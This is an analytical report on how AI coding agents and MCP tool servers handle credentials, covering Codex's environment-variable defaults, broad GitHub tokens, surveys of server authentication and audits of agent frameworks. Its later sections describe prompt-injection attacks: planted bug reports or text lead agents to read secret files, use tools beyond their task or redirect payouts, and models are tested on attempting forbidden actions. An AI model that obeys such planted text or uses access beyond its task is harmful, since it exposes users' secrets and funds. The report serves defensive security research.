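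OpenAI has had to make the same choice for everyone who uses Codex, and it has changed what Codex passes to shell commands at least three times.

Codex originally passed every command its whole environment, including the `OPENAI_API_KEY` it used to reach OpenAI's models. On May 22, 2025, OpenAI introduced a setting called `shell_environment_policy`, which by default passed on only a core set of variables such as `PATH` and `HOME`. According to the description of the change, commands might sometimes need the key, but passing it on "does not seem like a good default". In a test included in the description, a command run through Codex printed the key before the change and nothing afterwards.

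The setting builds each command's environment in five steps:

1. Codex starts with the full environment, the core set or nothing, depending on the value of `inherit`.
2. If the automatic filter is on, Codex removes variables whose names contain `KEY`, `SECRET` or `TOKEN`. (A comment in the original code lists only `KEY` and `TOKEN`.)
3. Codex removes variables that match the user's own exclusion patterns, such as `AWS_*`.
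4. Codex adds any variables to which the user has assigned a value in the setting.
5. If the user has supplied a list of variables to include, Codex removes everything that isn't on it.

On August 7, 2025, eleven weeks after introducing the setting, OpenAI changed the starting point in step 1 from the core set to the full environment. Michael Bolin, who made the change, wrote in its description that defaulting to the core set had been "too clever". He added that users could always choose which variables to give Codex when they start it.

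That is true of a variable Codex doesn't need, such as the release team's Slack token. It doesn't help with a key that Codex itself reads from its environment, because the user can't withhold that key from Codex's commands without also withholding it from Codex. OpenAI had set out to solve this problem in May.

The August change had a limited effect because the filter in step 2 stayed on. Commands began to receive `DATABASE_URL`, but not `GITHUB_TOKEN` or `OPENAI_API_KEY`. A later version of OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* describes this combination as the default.

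The current version of the sample is different. OpenAI still gives the full environment as the default for step 1, but now says that Codex skips the filter unless the user turns it on. Under OpenAI's published rules, a command would receive the following variables if the user had changed nothing:

| Default | `PATH` | `DATABASE_URL` | `GITHUB_TOKEN` | `OPENAI_API_KEY` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 22, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
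| From May 22, 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| From August 7, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Current | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Codex has returned to the behavior that OpenAI considered a poor default in May 2025. The later change matters more to the release team because it lets commands use the GitHub token. Neither version of the sample gives a reason for this change. The current sample does show the filter setting with the value that turns it on, which would protect developers who copied that line but not those who never opened the sample.

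A likely reason is that the filter broke tools that needed `GITHUB_TOKEN` or `SENTRY_API_TOKEN` (a key for an error-tracking service), as Vaughan explains in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, a guide written while the filter was still on by default. The user saw only that authentication had failed, not that Codex had removed the token.

Adding `GITHUB_TOKEN` to the include list in step 5 would not make `gh` work, because Codex had already removed the token in step 2. The developer could assign the token in step 4, but that would normally mean writing the secret into the configuration file. Vaughan recommends turning the filter off and listing only the variables that commands should get. But turning the filter off is enough to make `gh` work, so a developer in a hurry could stop there and pass on every other key.

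Even the guide gets one detail of the order wrong, at least by OpenAI's current account. Vaughan puts step 5 before step 4 and says that assigned values always remain, but OpenAI says the include list can still remove them. A developer who trusted the guide could assign a token, leave it off the list, and get another unexplained authentication failure.

OpenAI also gave way in a similar case that didn't involve keys. Codex had been removing variables whose names begin with `LD_`. These affect how Linux programs load shared code, and attackers can use them to make a program load their own code. The programmer Fitch showed that removing them broke legitimate work and proposed making the strictest protection optional. According to Fitch, OpenAI then stopped removing the variables in the command-line tool but kept the protection in a separate program that relays requests to its API. Users could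 report the commands that the protection broke, but would probably never have known when it helped them.

Another Codex default limits the damage. OpenAI says that commands in its standard sandbox have no network access unless the user enables it, and that Codex asks for approval before running a command that needs the network. A malicious script that found the GitHub token could not immediately send it anywhere. But `gh` needs the network too, so a developer who wants the code writer to open pull requests this way has to allow network access for the token to be useful.

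### The first sample servers

Many developers never deliberately choose a scope, because they start from a working example. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, argues that this is how the broad key spread among tool servers. The protocol's first specification didn't cover where a server should keep its credentials. He writes that almost all the sample servers released with it used the simplest and broadest kind: classic tokens for GitHub, personal access tokens for GitLab, and a username and password for the Postgres database. The official examples later improved, but by then thousands of developers had followed the originals.

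The early GitHub server largely supports his account. Anthropic, which created MCP, published an example configuration that put a `GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN` in the server's `env` block. MCP Server Directory, an independent catalog, has a setup guide for the server that tells users to generate a token with the `repo` scope for private repositories or `public_repo` for public ones. Trail of Bits also found long-lived keys in the configuration of official servers for GitLab and Postgres.

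The GitHub server didn't require a broad token. According to VIPS's engineering education site, it also accepted a GitHub App's installation token in the same place. A developer could have used the sample code unchanged with a token limited to one repository, although an installation token would have expired after an hour. Developers' tokens were broad because the instructions for creating them named a scope that would work for almost anyone.

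Later projects closely resemble the sample. Glama's *GitHub Enterprise MCP Server* describes a community-built server that uses the same variable name and requests the same two scopes. The name was probably copied, since GitHub's API doesn't require it and GitHub's own command-line program looks for `GITHUB_TOKEN`. The matching scopes are weaker evidence of copying, because `repo` is the only classic GitHub scope that gives access to code in private repositories, and an author who had never seen the sample might have chosen it too.

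Skverer's survey of tool servers can't separate these explanations either, because it didn't trace which projects had copied from which. It found that just over half of the servers relied on static keys or access tokens. Copying probably explains the form of the configuration better than it explains the choice of a long-lived key, which was also the easiest credential to get from many services.

Broad-token examples are still in use after the sample server they came with was retired. Rapidevelopers' *How to use GitHub MCP Server*, a tutorial for the official server that replaced the sample, notes that the older package was deprecated in April 2025. The tutorial mentions fine-grained tokens but says that a classic token with `repo` and two other scopes "covers most use cases". This advice is sensible when the writer doesn't know what readers need, but it leads almost all of them to create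 a token with more access than they need.

GitHub advises users of its server to grant only the permissions they need, and the first scope it lists under that advice is `repo`. OpenAI's current sample configuration has an entry for a GitHub server that allows only one tool, `list_issues`, but requests the `repo` scope. The entry is meant to show how the settings work, but a developer who copied it would get an agent that can only list issues, with a credential that can also change code.

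### Whether agents in one process can trust each other

Developers can also argue that sharing credentials is reasonable because separate tokens would add work without adding a real barrier. Agents that run in one process for one user arguably form a single trust domain, a group of programs with no security boundary between them. If the developer gave the issue reader a narrow token and the code writer a broad one, both tokens would sit in the same memory, and an agent that could run code there could use either. The user who started the agents could also do everything they do.

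A related argument is that limits should be set outside the framework. LangGraph and similar frameworks run functions that the application's developer supplies, and they have no information about which GitHub permission a function needs or which users may see which repository. Terminals likewise don't restrict which commands their users may run. Anyone who wants a restriction adds it with a container, a separate account or a narrower token. Bolin made a similar argument in explaining the August change to Codex, saying that users could control the environment themselves.

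The comparison with a terminal fails because a terminal runs what its user types, while an agent may also follow instructions in text written by strangers. On a public repository, the issue reader reads bug reports from anyone with a GitHub account, while the release poster reads only what the orchestrator sends it. A malicious report could therefore take over the issue reader without reaching the release poster, even though both run for the same user in the same process. Web browsers face a similar problem because they run strangers' code under the user's account, so modern browsers run web pages in separate processes with fewer permissions than the browser itself.

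Which side is right about a particular agent depends largely on whether it can run code. If the issue reader has only the `read_issue` function, its model can't inspect the process's memory, so it can't get the code writer's token unless the function has a serious flaw. Giving that function a narrow token then limits what an attacker can do, even if a broad token is stored next to it. If the issue reader also has a shell under the developer's account, it may be able to read the code writer's token, and the case for sharing one token is much stronger. The developer would have to isolate the two agents, for instance in separate containers, before separate tokens did much to contain an attack. Even without isolation, separate tokens would let the developer revoke one agent's access without stopping the other.

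Sharing a token is also reasonable among agents that read the same material and need the same access. If the developer started three copies of the code writer to fix three bugs in one repository, separate tokens would not reduce what a misled copy could do. Sharing suits the release team poorly because its issue reader handles the least trustworthy text and needs the least access, yet uses the same GitHub token as the agent that needs the most.

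Defenders of sharing are right that a framework can't determine the correct permissions for every task, but it can still set a default for when the developer specifies nothing. MCP's Python SDK has no information about a local server's job either, yet it withholds most of the host's environment variables unless the developer configures more. Developers who need another variable have to name it, a small inconvenience similar to the one OpenAI removed for Codex users after eleven weeks.

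## What studies of MCP servers and their configurations found

The authentication a tool server requires from its callers is separate from the credential it uses with the service behind it. A study of caller authentication would rate a server well for requiring OAuth, even if that server called GitHub with a service account key that lasts a year.

Reports often merge the two questions. SkillsIndex, a directory that scores AI tools, says that 53 percent of "authenticated servers" rely on static API keys and only 8.5 percent use OAuth. It credits a firm that examined about 7,000 public servers. In an October 2025 study by the security company Astrix, the same two percentages describe the credentials that servers need for the services they call.

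### The Astrix study

Skverer, who ran the study, searched GitHub for the servers. GitHub's search API returns at most 1,000 results per query, so he ran many narrow queries. Some matched code that imports an MCP software development kit in a particular language, and others matched the name of Claude Desktop's configuration file. He sorted the results by stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like.

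This produced 5,205 repositories. Skverer downloaded each one's README, which explains how to install and use the software, and had a language model answer fixed questions about it. The questions were whether the repository held a real server, which type of credential the server used, and how the server received it.

| Finding | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a credential | 88% | All servers |
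| Uses a static API key or access token | 53% | All servers |
| Uses OAuth | 8.5% | All servers |
| Mentions a credential of unknown type | 26.4% | All servers |
| Takes the key from an environment variable | 79% | Servers that use API keys |

The shares for the three types add up to the 88 percent, so the 53 percent is a share of all servers, not just those that need a credential. Among the servers whose credential the model could classify, about 86 percent used a static one. Even if every unclassified server used OAuth, static credentials would still be more common, at 53 percent compared with 35 percent.

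The 79 percent figure leaves out personal access tokens, so it doesn't cover servers like GitHub's. Since 53 percent of servers use API keys or access tokens, at most about 42 percent of all servers are known to take an API key from the environment. The figure is also weak evidence of carelessness, because local servers that take credentials from the environment are following the MCP specification. Astrix's own secret wrapper, which fetches keys from a vault, also passes them to the server in environment variables.

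### What a README can show

About 30 percent of the repositories did not contain a real server but something else, such as a tutorial or a copy of another project. Removing them leaves roughly 3,640 servers, compared with the 5,200 in Astrix's title. Skverer seems to have used the smaller count, since he puts his collection at about 19 percent of an estimated 20,000 servers on GitHub, which would be 3,800.

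The smaller base has little effect on the percentages. In a random sample of 3,640, the margin of error on 53 percent would be less than two points. But this sample came from the top of a ranking, so its results describe the top-ranked servers. Skverer argues that collecting 19 percent of all servers keeps the deviation small, but a large sample doesn't correct for how the servers were selected. His estimate of 20,000 servers in total is also largely a judgment. GitHub's search suggested about 50,000 related repositories, and he reduced that number because projects with few stars are less likely to be real servers.

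Sorting by stars may help show which servers people run. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 8,401 valid projects from six online directories and classified more than half as low-value or abandoned. Skverer's method probably skipped many of these. But it counts a server with a dozen users the same as one with a hundred thousand, and it misses companies that run a remote server without publishing the code. OAuth is probably more common among those companies, because a server that uses it may have to manage separate tokens for many users.

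The language model is another source of error. Skverer writes that it was probably wrong about whether some servers needed a credential, and that the large unclassified group suggests it had trouble identifying types. He doesn't report checking its results against a person's reading of the READMEs, so the size of the error is unknown.

The study is good evidence that servers usually connect to services with long-lived keys, but it doesn't show how much those keys permit, because a README can't show that. If a README tells users to create a GitHub token, one reader may paste in a classic token with the `repo` scope and another a fine-grained token for a single repository. The study would count both as the same static credential. Skverer also tried to separate servers with sensitive tools from those with harmless ones, but the model couldn't do it from the documentation.

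### Trend Micro's count of `.env` files

In *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro report collecting the source code of 19,402 MCP servers and finding that 9,294 of them, or 48 percent, recommend keeping keys in a `.env` file. They consider this as unsafe as the alternative they describe, writing the key into a plain-text JSON configuration file, because both put several secrets in one place.

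This is consistent with Astrix's 79 percent, because the values in a `.env` file become environment variables and the same server can therefore belong to both groups.

Trend Micro's sample contains almost as many servers as Astrix thinks exist on GitHub, so it probably includes many of the tutorials and copies that Astrix removed. Oliveira and Fiser say they examined code, documentation and usage patterns, but they don't say how they decided that a project "recommends" a `.env` file or how often they got it wrong. Recommending a `.env` file also doesn't mean that a key has leaked. If the file stays on the developer's laptop, it exposes the key only to other programs there until someone copies or publishes it.

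### How scanners find leaked keys

Some developers do publish it, usually by committing a configuration file to a public repository. Companies that search for such mistakes look for strings that resemble credentials, then try to discard the false alarms. *Agent Audit* (2026), which presents a scanner for agent software, describes three stages, and GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, adds a fourth:

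1. The scanner compares text with known patterns. Amazon's access keys, for example, often begin with `AKIA`, and a database address with a password in it has a recognizable form. *Agent Audit* uses more than 40 patterns.
2. It measures how random the string looks, because real keys are random and placeholders usually aren't.
3. It considers the surroundings. A string in a test file or an example is less likely to be a real key.
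4. For services it knows how to contact, GitGuardian checks whether the key works.

The usual measure of randomness is Shannon entropy. If each distinct character *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the string, the entropy in bits per character is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

A scanner that relied on entropy could easily mistake the placeholder `your-api-key` for a short key. Its entropy is 3.25 bits per character, close to the 3.58 of a string of twelve different characters, while the placeholder `xxxxxxxxxxxx` has an entropy of 0.

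*We Scanned 463 Public MCP Configs*, published by the consultancy DSE Experts in August 2026, reports that the company's first scan found 145 committed credentials. When staff checked them, 107 were placeholders such as `YOUR KEY GOES HERE`. Others were references to a variable or a password manager, which is what a careful developer would write. After the company corrected the scanner, 27 credentials remained. It did not test whether any of them worked, because it considers using someone else's key unauthorized access. Another 16 values in authentication fields looked random enough to be secrets.

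The 27 credentials came from 463 files, so at most 6 percent of the files contained one. This rate is useful because GitGuardian's much larger count comes without a total from which to calculate a rate.

### GitGuardian's 24,008 secrets

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. Of these, 2,117, or 8.8 percent, worked when GitGuardian found them. The company doesn't say how many configuration files it examined, so its count doesn't show how likely a developer is to expose a secret. MCP files accounted for less than 0.1 percent of the 28.65 million new secrets GitGuardian found in all public GitHub commits that year.

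Some of the remaining keys had been revoked by their owners, but GitGuardian couldn't check others, such as passwords for private systems, so 8.8 percent is the minimum share that worked. GitGuardian estimates that about a tenth of all the valid secrets it finds have inherently little impact because they belong to test systems or accounts with few permissions.

The report's web version, GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026), breaks down the working keys:

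| Type of working key | Share |
|---|---|
| Google API key | 19.2% |
| PostgreSQL database address with its login | 14% |
| Firecrawl (collects web pages) | 11.9% |
| Perplexity (AI search) | 11.2% |
| Brave Search | 11% |

According to the page's text above this list, database addresses make up 14 percent of all leaked MCP secrets, which is a different claim. Either way, about a third of the working keys were for searching or collecting web pages. A thief could run up a bill with one of those keys but would learn little about its owner. The roughly 300 database logins are more worrying.

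GitHub and Slack tokens, the kind the release team uses, are not in the top five. One likely reason is that GitHub blocks many common credentials before they reach a public repository. DSE Experts still found one string in the format of a GitHub token and one in the format of a Slack token. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) found that configuration examples in the server directory mcp.so can expose server owners' GitHub tokens. An attacker could use these tokens to alter the server that other people install.

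A few MCP servers have a key written into their code. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) describes the Excel Master MCP Server, whose code contained a working key for Google's Gemini model in plain text, so everyone who installed the server also received its developer's key.

GitGuardian has an interest in finding leaked secrets, so *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) keeps the company's figures separate from peer-reviewed evidence. However, the company has revised its count for 2024 downward. It originally reported 23.8 million secrets, but the 34 percent increase in its 2026 report implies about 21.4 million for that year, presumably because GitGuardian reprocessed its older data with a stricter filter for false alarms. In the company's internal tests, at least 99 percent of the secrets that passed the new filter were genuine.

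An earlier scan suggests that MCP projects expose secrets about as often as other public repositories. GitGuardian's *A Look Into the Secrets of MCP*, written when the protocol was less than six months old, covered 3,829 public repositories listed by Smithery, another server directory. It found at least one secret in 202 of them, or about 5 percent, compared with 4.6 percent of public repositories in general. The rate was the same for local and remote servers.

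### What remote servers ask of their callers

The best measurement of the caller's side comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They sent the opening message of an MCP session to 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines that index internet-connected machines, and 7,973 returned a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that 99 were real MCP servers.

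| What the server asks of callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

A server that requires no authentication lets anyone who finds it use whatever credential it holds, as AgenticMail's did. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined, however, were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. One exception was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, which let any caller query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

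A second scan, reported in *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), confirmed 640 servers in July 2026 and tested 414 of them by calling their tools. Of those 414, 91.8 percent had no OAuth, compared with about 70 percent in Zhou and colleagues' study, counting servers that require a static key, which also lack OAuth. Padilla drew candidates from eleven sources, including package registries and a site for hosting demos, which may have brought in more hobby projects. Servers that require no authentication are also easier to test, which would have raised the figure if it affected which servers Padilla tested.

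DSE Experts has even weaker evidence for its main claim, that two thirds of remote servers have no authentication. In the configuration files it studied, 109 of 163 remote servers had no authentication settings. But a host that uses OAuth often needs only the server's address in the file, because the login starts after the server refuses the host's first request. Some of the 109 may work this way, and DSE Experts would have had to contact them to find out.

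Using OAuth on the caller's side doesn't guarantee a sound check either. Zhou and colleagues could fully test only 119 of the 2,428 OAuth servers, and found at least one flaw in each. Of the 119, 81 also used OAuth to reach another service on the user's behalf. In those 81, at least, the user's own permissions limit what the server can do. The selection was too narrow to apply the proportion to remote servers in general.

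### Whether servers tie their authority to the caller

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, came closest to measuring the release team's problem. They examined the code of 6,137 servers for what they call caller identity confusion, in which a server obtains authority once and then uses it for whoever calls. Their program traced the path from each tool request to the sensitive operation at its end, such as running a command or contacting a service, and searched that path for a check that applied to the particular caller. Where the code was ambiguous, the researchers ran the tool to see whether the call succeeded.

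By this test, 2,846 servers, or 46.4 percent, were insecure. Some made no check, some checked once and reused the stored result, and others relied on partial checks while running. A Slack server and a server for Amazon's billing data, for example, each logged in at start-up with a powerful credential and used it for every later request.

The reported share of insecure servers may be too low. The researchers' breakdown lists 2,554 servers as secure, which leaves 737 in neither group. Excluding those 737, 52.7 percent were insecure. Popular projects were no more secure than obscure ones. Of the 66 classified servers with more than 1,000 stars, about 65 percent were insecure, compared with 52 percent of those with 50 stars or fewer. This is a reason to doubt that Astrix's preference for starred projects skewed its results in either direction.

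In another respect, 46.4 percent overstates the danger. The attacker in the study can send requests to the server over a network, but many of these servers run on a developer's own machine and communicate only with the program that started them. The release team's GitHub server would presumably fail the test even though it follows MCP's guidance. An outsider couldn't reach it directly, but the result is still relevant for agents that share a host, because the issue reader and the code writer could both reach the server and it would treat them alike.

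Unlike Astrix and Trend Micro, the researchers checked their program's accuracy. On 100 sample projects, it missed 8 to 10 percent of the authorization code, depending on the programming language, and reported authorization code that wasn't there in 4 to 5 percent of cases. Missed checks would make some servers look less secure than they are, but not nearly enough to account for the result.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, traced sensitive values through the code of 10,655 servers. In 1,317 of them, or 12.4 percent, such a value could reach a log, an outgoing request or a tool's reply. For example, a server might return an error message that contains its request to GitHub, including the token. The host would pass that message to the model, and a subagent that could previously only use the token through the server would then have a copy of it.

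Credentials made up 56 percent of the sensitive items that Yan and colleagues identified, but that figure includes all the items the servers handled, whether or not they leaked. The share of the 1,317 leaks that involve credentials could be higher or lower. The method also finds possible data paths, some of which data may never take in practice. Several researchers worked on both this study and the one by Huang and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.

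### The studies compared

| Study | Sample | Method | Main finding | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer (Astrix) | 5,205 repositories, about 3,640 with real servers | Language model reads READMEs | Towards services: 53% static credentials, 8.5% OAuth | Sells credential management for agents |
| Oliveira and Fiser (Trend Micro) | 19,402 servers' source code | Review of code and documentation, few details | 48% recommend a `.env` file | Sells security software, including secret scanning |
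| GitGuardian, first scan | 3,829 repositories | Secret scanner | About 5% contain a secret | Sells secret detection |
| GitGuardian, 2026 report | MCP files on public GitHub, number not given | Secret scanner with live checks | 24,008 secrets, 2,117 working | Sells secret detection |
| Huang and colleagues | 6,137 servers | Code analysis, some live tests | 46.4% don't tie authority to the caller | University researchers |
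| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | Network probes | From callers: 40.55% ask for nothing, 30.45% for OAuth | University researchers |
| Yan and colleagues | 10,655 servers | Code analysis | 12.4% could leak sensitive data | University researchers |
| Padilla | 414 live remote servers | Live tests of tools | From callers: 91.8% don't use OAuth | Independent security researcher |
| DSE Experts | 463 configuration files | Pattern scanner, no live checks | 27 committed credentials | Sells AI security consulting |

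None of these studies shows whether servers' handling of credentials has improved or worsened. GitGuardian's monthly count of secrets in MCP files peaked in August 2025 and stayed high for the rest of the year, but MCP use was also growing, and the rate of secrets per file can't be calculated without the number of files. Astrix has only one measurement, from 2025, which *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) still cited in November 2026 as evidence that static secrets "remain the norm".

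The OAuth figures of 8.5 percent in October 2025, 30 percent in May 2026 and about 8 percent in July don't form a trend. The first covers the credentials servers present to other services, while the other two cover what servers request from callers, and all three come from different populations. Remote servers also appear and disappear quickly. Of 464 that Padilla confirmed in one run, 41.6 percent were gone by the next, three days later. Repeating Astrix's search on the same repositories, with the same questions, would be a better test of whether OAuth use is changing.

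## What audits of agent frameworks found

If the release team were one Python program, its four agents could share a GitHub token without a tool server, and the studies of MCP servers would not include them. Four audits from 2026 examined the frameworks that developers use to write such programs. Two deal with credentials, and the others with what happens between a model requesting an action and a tool carrying it out.

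### The 93 percent figure

In March 2026, Grantex, which offers an authorization system for AI agents, published an audit of 30 popular agent projects, including LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people run on their own machines. According to CraftedSignal's *Unscoped API Keys in AI Agent Frameworks*, a brief for security teams, 93 percent of the projects relied on unscoped API keys as their only means of authentication. No project gave each agent a cryptographic identity to prove which agent it was, and none could revoke an individual agent's access. In multi-agent systems, child agents inherited their parents' full credentials, with no option to narrow them.

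It isn't clear which kind of key the 93 percent figure refers to. LangGraph and CrewAI are libraries, which developers don't log in to, but a program built with one may use a key for the model provider, keys for services such as GitHub, and a key that outside callers must present to reach the agents. CraftedSignal describes an attacker who uses a stolen key to authenticate to the framework and control an agent, which fits a key for callers. The result about child agents fits keys for outside services better. The difference matters because a thief with the release team's model key could run up a bill but couldn't change code on GitHub.

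A framework also doesn't decide a key's scope. The same LangGraph program can run with a classic GitHub token or with one limited to reading issues in one repository, because GitHub enforces the limits. The 93 percent figure may therefore mean only that 28 projects have no setting for scope, in which case their users' keys could still be scoped.

A second summary, Pixee's *93% of AI Agent Frameworks Have Zero Identity Controls* (2026), gives conflicting figures. It opens with the claim that 93 percent of frameworks can't revoke one misbehaving agent without replacing every credential, but later reports that none support revoking a single agent, so the opening figure should have been 100 percent. Neither summary explains how the auditors chose the 30 projects, which versions they examined, or what they accepted as evidence.

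CraftedSignal's brief also lists grantex.dev, the website that published the audit, as an "indicator of compromise", a sign that an attacker has been in a network. Most likely a program extracted the address from the report and nobody checked the result. The main figures are probably copied correctly, since Pixee gives the same ones, but the brief is a poor basis for more detailed claims.

Grantex advertises the properties that the audit found missing: a verifiable identity for each agent and authority that is scoped, time-limited and revocable. In a forum post titled *Open authorization protocol for OpenAI Agents*, the product's developer gives their absence as the reason for building it. The auditors therefore had a reason to choose these criteria and to grade strictly, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

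*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), an independent academic survey, reports that the makers of many frameworks tell developers to store API keys in unencrypted environment variables, and that agent software has no standard practice for protecting credentials. This supports the claim that frameworks treat a key as an ordinary string, but it doesn't show how much access the keys grant.

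### One framework run, two inspected, one specification read

Dantuluri and Sundi compared nine token formats and also judged three agent frameworks and MCP's authorization rules. They assume that an attacker completely controls the model's output. A system passes only if the agent still can't exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it. This standard is demanding, but the results don't depend on how well a particular model resists manipulation.

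They considered four attacks. For the release team, these would be:

- A bug report persuades the issue reader to use its legitimate access for an outsider.
- A thief copies the GitHub token and uses it from another machine.
- Planted text leads an agent to use a permission that its task doesn't require.
- An attacker takes over one subagent, which can then reach far more than its own job involves.

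| Software | Version | Method | Attacks that the defaults don't prevent | Requirements met, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 1.2.10 | Ran it with a scripted agent | All four | None |
| CrewAI | 1.15.13 | Inspected the code that runs tools | All four | None |
| AutoGen | 0.7.5 | Inspected the code that runs tools | All four | None |
| MCP authorization | July 28, 2026 | Read the specification | Three, with partial protection against token theft | One in full, five in part |

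The LangGraph result has the most direct evidence. Dantuluri and Sundi built a working LangGraph program, replaced the model with a script, and had the script request tools outside its task. LangGraph ran them. LangGraph looks up each requested tool by name among those the developer has supplied, so the script must have requested tools that were available to it. The test therefore shows that LangGraph doesn't limit an agent to the tools its current task needs, but not that an agent can use a tool the developer left out.

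This makes the score of zero look harsh. One of the eight requirements is that something other than the model decides what an agent may do. A tool list does that, if crudely, but Dantuluri and Sundi give no partial credit for it. In the example of the token with 200 combinations of repository and action, giving the issue reader only `read_issue` removed 160 of them.

Other requirements would be hard for a framework to meet alone. GitHub controls whether a copied GitHub token works on another machine, how long the token lasts, and how quickly revocation takes effect. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system, but they reply that this is the problem, because nothing else supplies one by default. That fairly describes what a developer gets after installing LangGraph. As a comparison between LangGraph and MCP, though, it only shows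 that MCP has a chapter on OAuth and LangGraph doesn't.

MCP gets full marks for short-lived credentials, although its specification only recommends them. It gets partial credit for tying each token to one server, so a thief can't use it at another, and for having the server check tokens outside the model. It gets no credit for narrowing authority at each handoff.

These points apply only to servers that use MCP's optional authorization rules. The release team's local GitHub server takes its token from an `env` block, so it would get none of the protection that the score reflects.

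### The default runtime

The first evidence in the same paper's abstract is that a "default agent runtime" fails against all four attacks. Dantuluri and Sundi wrote this runtime themselves to model what they consider common practice, so it isn't LangGraph, CrewAI or any other product. The runtime gives the main agent one broad bearer credential, passes it unchanged to subagents and tools, and lets the model decide whether an action is allowed.

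The attacks had to succeed under that design, because the attacker controls the model, the model makes every decision, and the credential permits everything. The experiment is a useful check that the reasoning holds when implemented in code, but it isn't evidence that developers build agents this way, because that was an assumption.

In 2,000 randomized scenarios, a compromised subagent in the default runtime could reach all 8,100 actions in a simulated environment. The researchers chose the environment's size and issued a credential that covered all of it, so the 8,100 figure reflects their setup and is not a measurement. They correctly conclude that, with a shared broad credential, the possible damage grows with everything the account can reach, however small the subagent's job. A fine-grained token for one repository would expose far fewer actions.

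Outside researchers can't rerun the comparison because Dantuluri and Sundi have not released their implementation. But they describe the design in enough detail for someone to build a similar one, and anyone can repeat the LangGraph test on the public version they name.

### Checks on the values in a tool call

A tool list determines which functions an agent can call, but not whether a particular call is acceptable. Suppose a misleading message from a customer causes a shop's support agent to refund $2,000 instead of $20. The refund tool is on the agent's list, and 2,000 is a valid number. To stop the refund, another part of the program has to check the amount against a rule that the model can't change.

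In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, independent researcher Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined a fixed snapshot of the public source code for each of four pieces of software: LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex (another framework for building agents) and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, which gives agents tools for handling payments. The researcher checked whether, before a tool runs, the software compares the actual values in the model's request with a policy and refuses the request if they don't match or the check fails.

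| Software | Code examined | Checks or limits by default | What the developer can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Commit `00ad96c` | Tool's name and, usually, the form of its arguments | A step in which a person approves the call |
| LangGraph | Commit `bdb323e` | Tool's name and, usually, the form of its arguments | A step in which a person approves the call |
| LlamaIndex | Version 0.14.23 | Tool's name | An approval step inside an individual tool |
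| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Commits `0b4961f` and `f54c9e6` | List of permitted actions, plus the limits of the Stripe key | A narrower Stripe key |

None of the four had the check. LangChain offers callbacks, functions that run when the agent uses a tool, but a callback's return value doesn't stop the call. In LlamaIndex, a request for a tool that doesn't exist produces an error message for the model, so an attacker's failed attempt looks like an ordinary mistake. Stripe's toolkit passes on the amount, the customer and other details as the model wrote them. Stripe also runs a remote tool server that may perform checks the toolkit doesn't, but its internal code isn't public.

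Mellafe Zuvic confirmed the reading of LangChain by running it with a mock payment system. The test used a fixed request as a stand-in for a misled model's output. The request was to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain made the change. A companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result. The code for these tests is public, as is the code for ScopeGate, the same researcher's program that adds the missing check.

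This audit isn't about credentials, and giving every agent a perfectly narrow one would not prevent the kind of mistake it found. Stripe's restricted keys, for example, can permit or forbid refunds, but that setting doesn't distinguish a $20 refund from a $2,000 one.

In other cases, checking the values in a request can limit access as a narrow token would. A policy that compared the repository in each request with an approved list would restrict the issue reader just as writing the repository's name into `read_issue` did. An agent that got hold of the token could bypass either restriction.

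The missing check matters only if models request actions they shouldn't. Mellafe Zuvic summarizes a companion test of 27 models, in which planted text presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. Twelve inexpensive models attempted the action in 60 percent of trials on average, compared with 19 percent for fifteen flagship models. Individual models ranged from 0 to 100 percent. One person wrote all the scenarios, and each lasted a single turn, so the averages could be quite different with other scenarios. But given the range between models, a developer who relies on the model to refuse may lose that protection when the agent switches to another model.

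### Attacks on agents with a live model

In *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks*, Lazer, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested agents in which a real model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, made the decisions. Their study covers LangChain 1.2.17, LangGraph 1.1.10, AutoGen 0.7.5 and OpenClaw 2026.6.11. They ran twelve experiments across seven trust boundaries. They use "trust boundary" to mean a point where data or a request passes between parts of a system that have different privileges, so the receiving part should check it. The seven boundaries separate the model from the user, from outside content and from its tools, and the agent from its files, execution environment, memory and other agents.

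In each experiment, the agents had an ordinary task, such as summarizing a report, and an attacker tried to make them do something else. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the unauthorized effect occurred, not if an agent merely proposed a harmful command.

These are the results that bear most directly on delegation:

| Attack | LangChain | LangGraph | AutoGen | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
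| Text presents reading a secret file as part of the task | Used the tool | Used the tool | Did not | Used the tool |
| Instruction combines available tools to read a secret | Read it | Read it | Read it | Read it |
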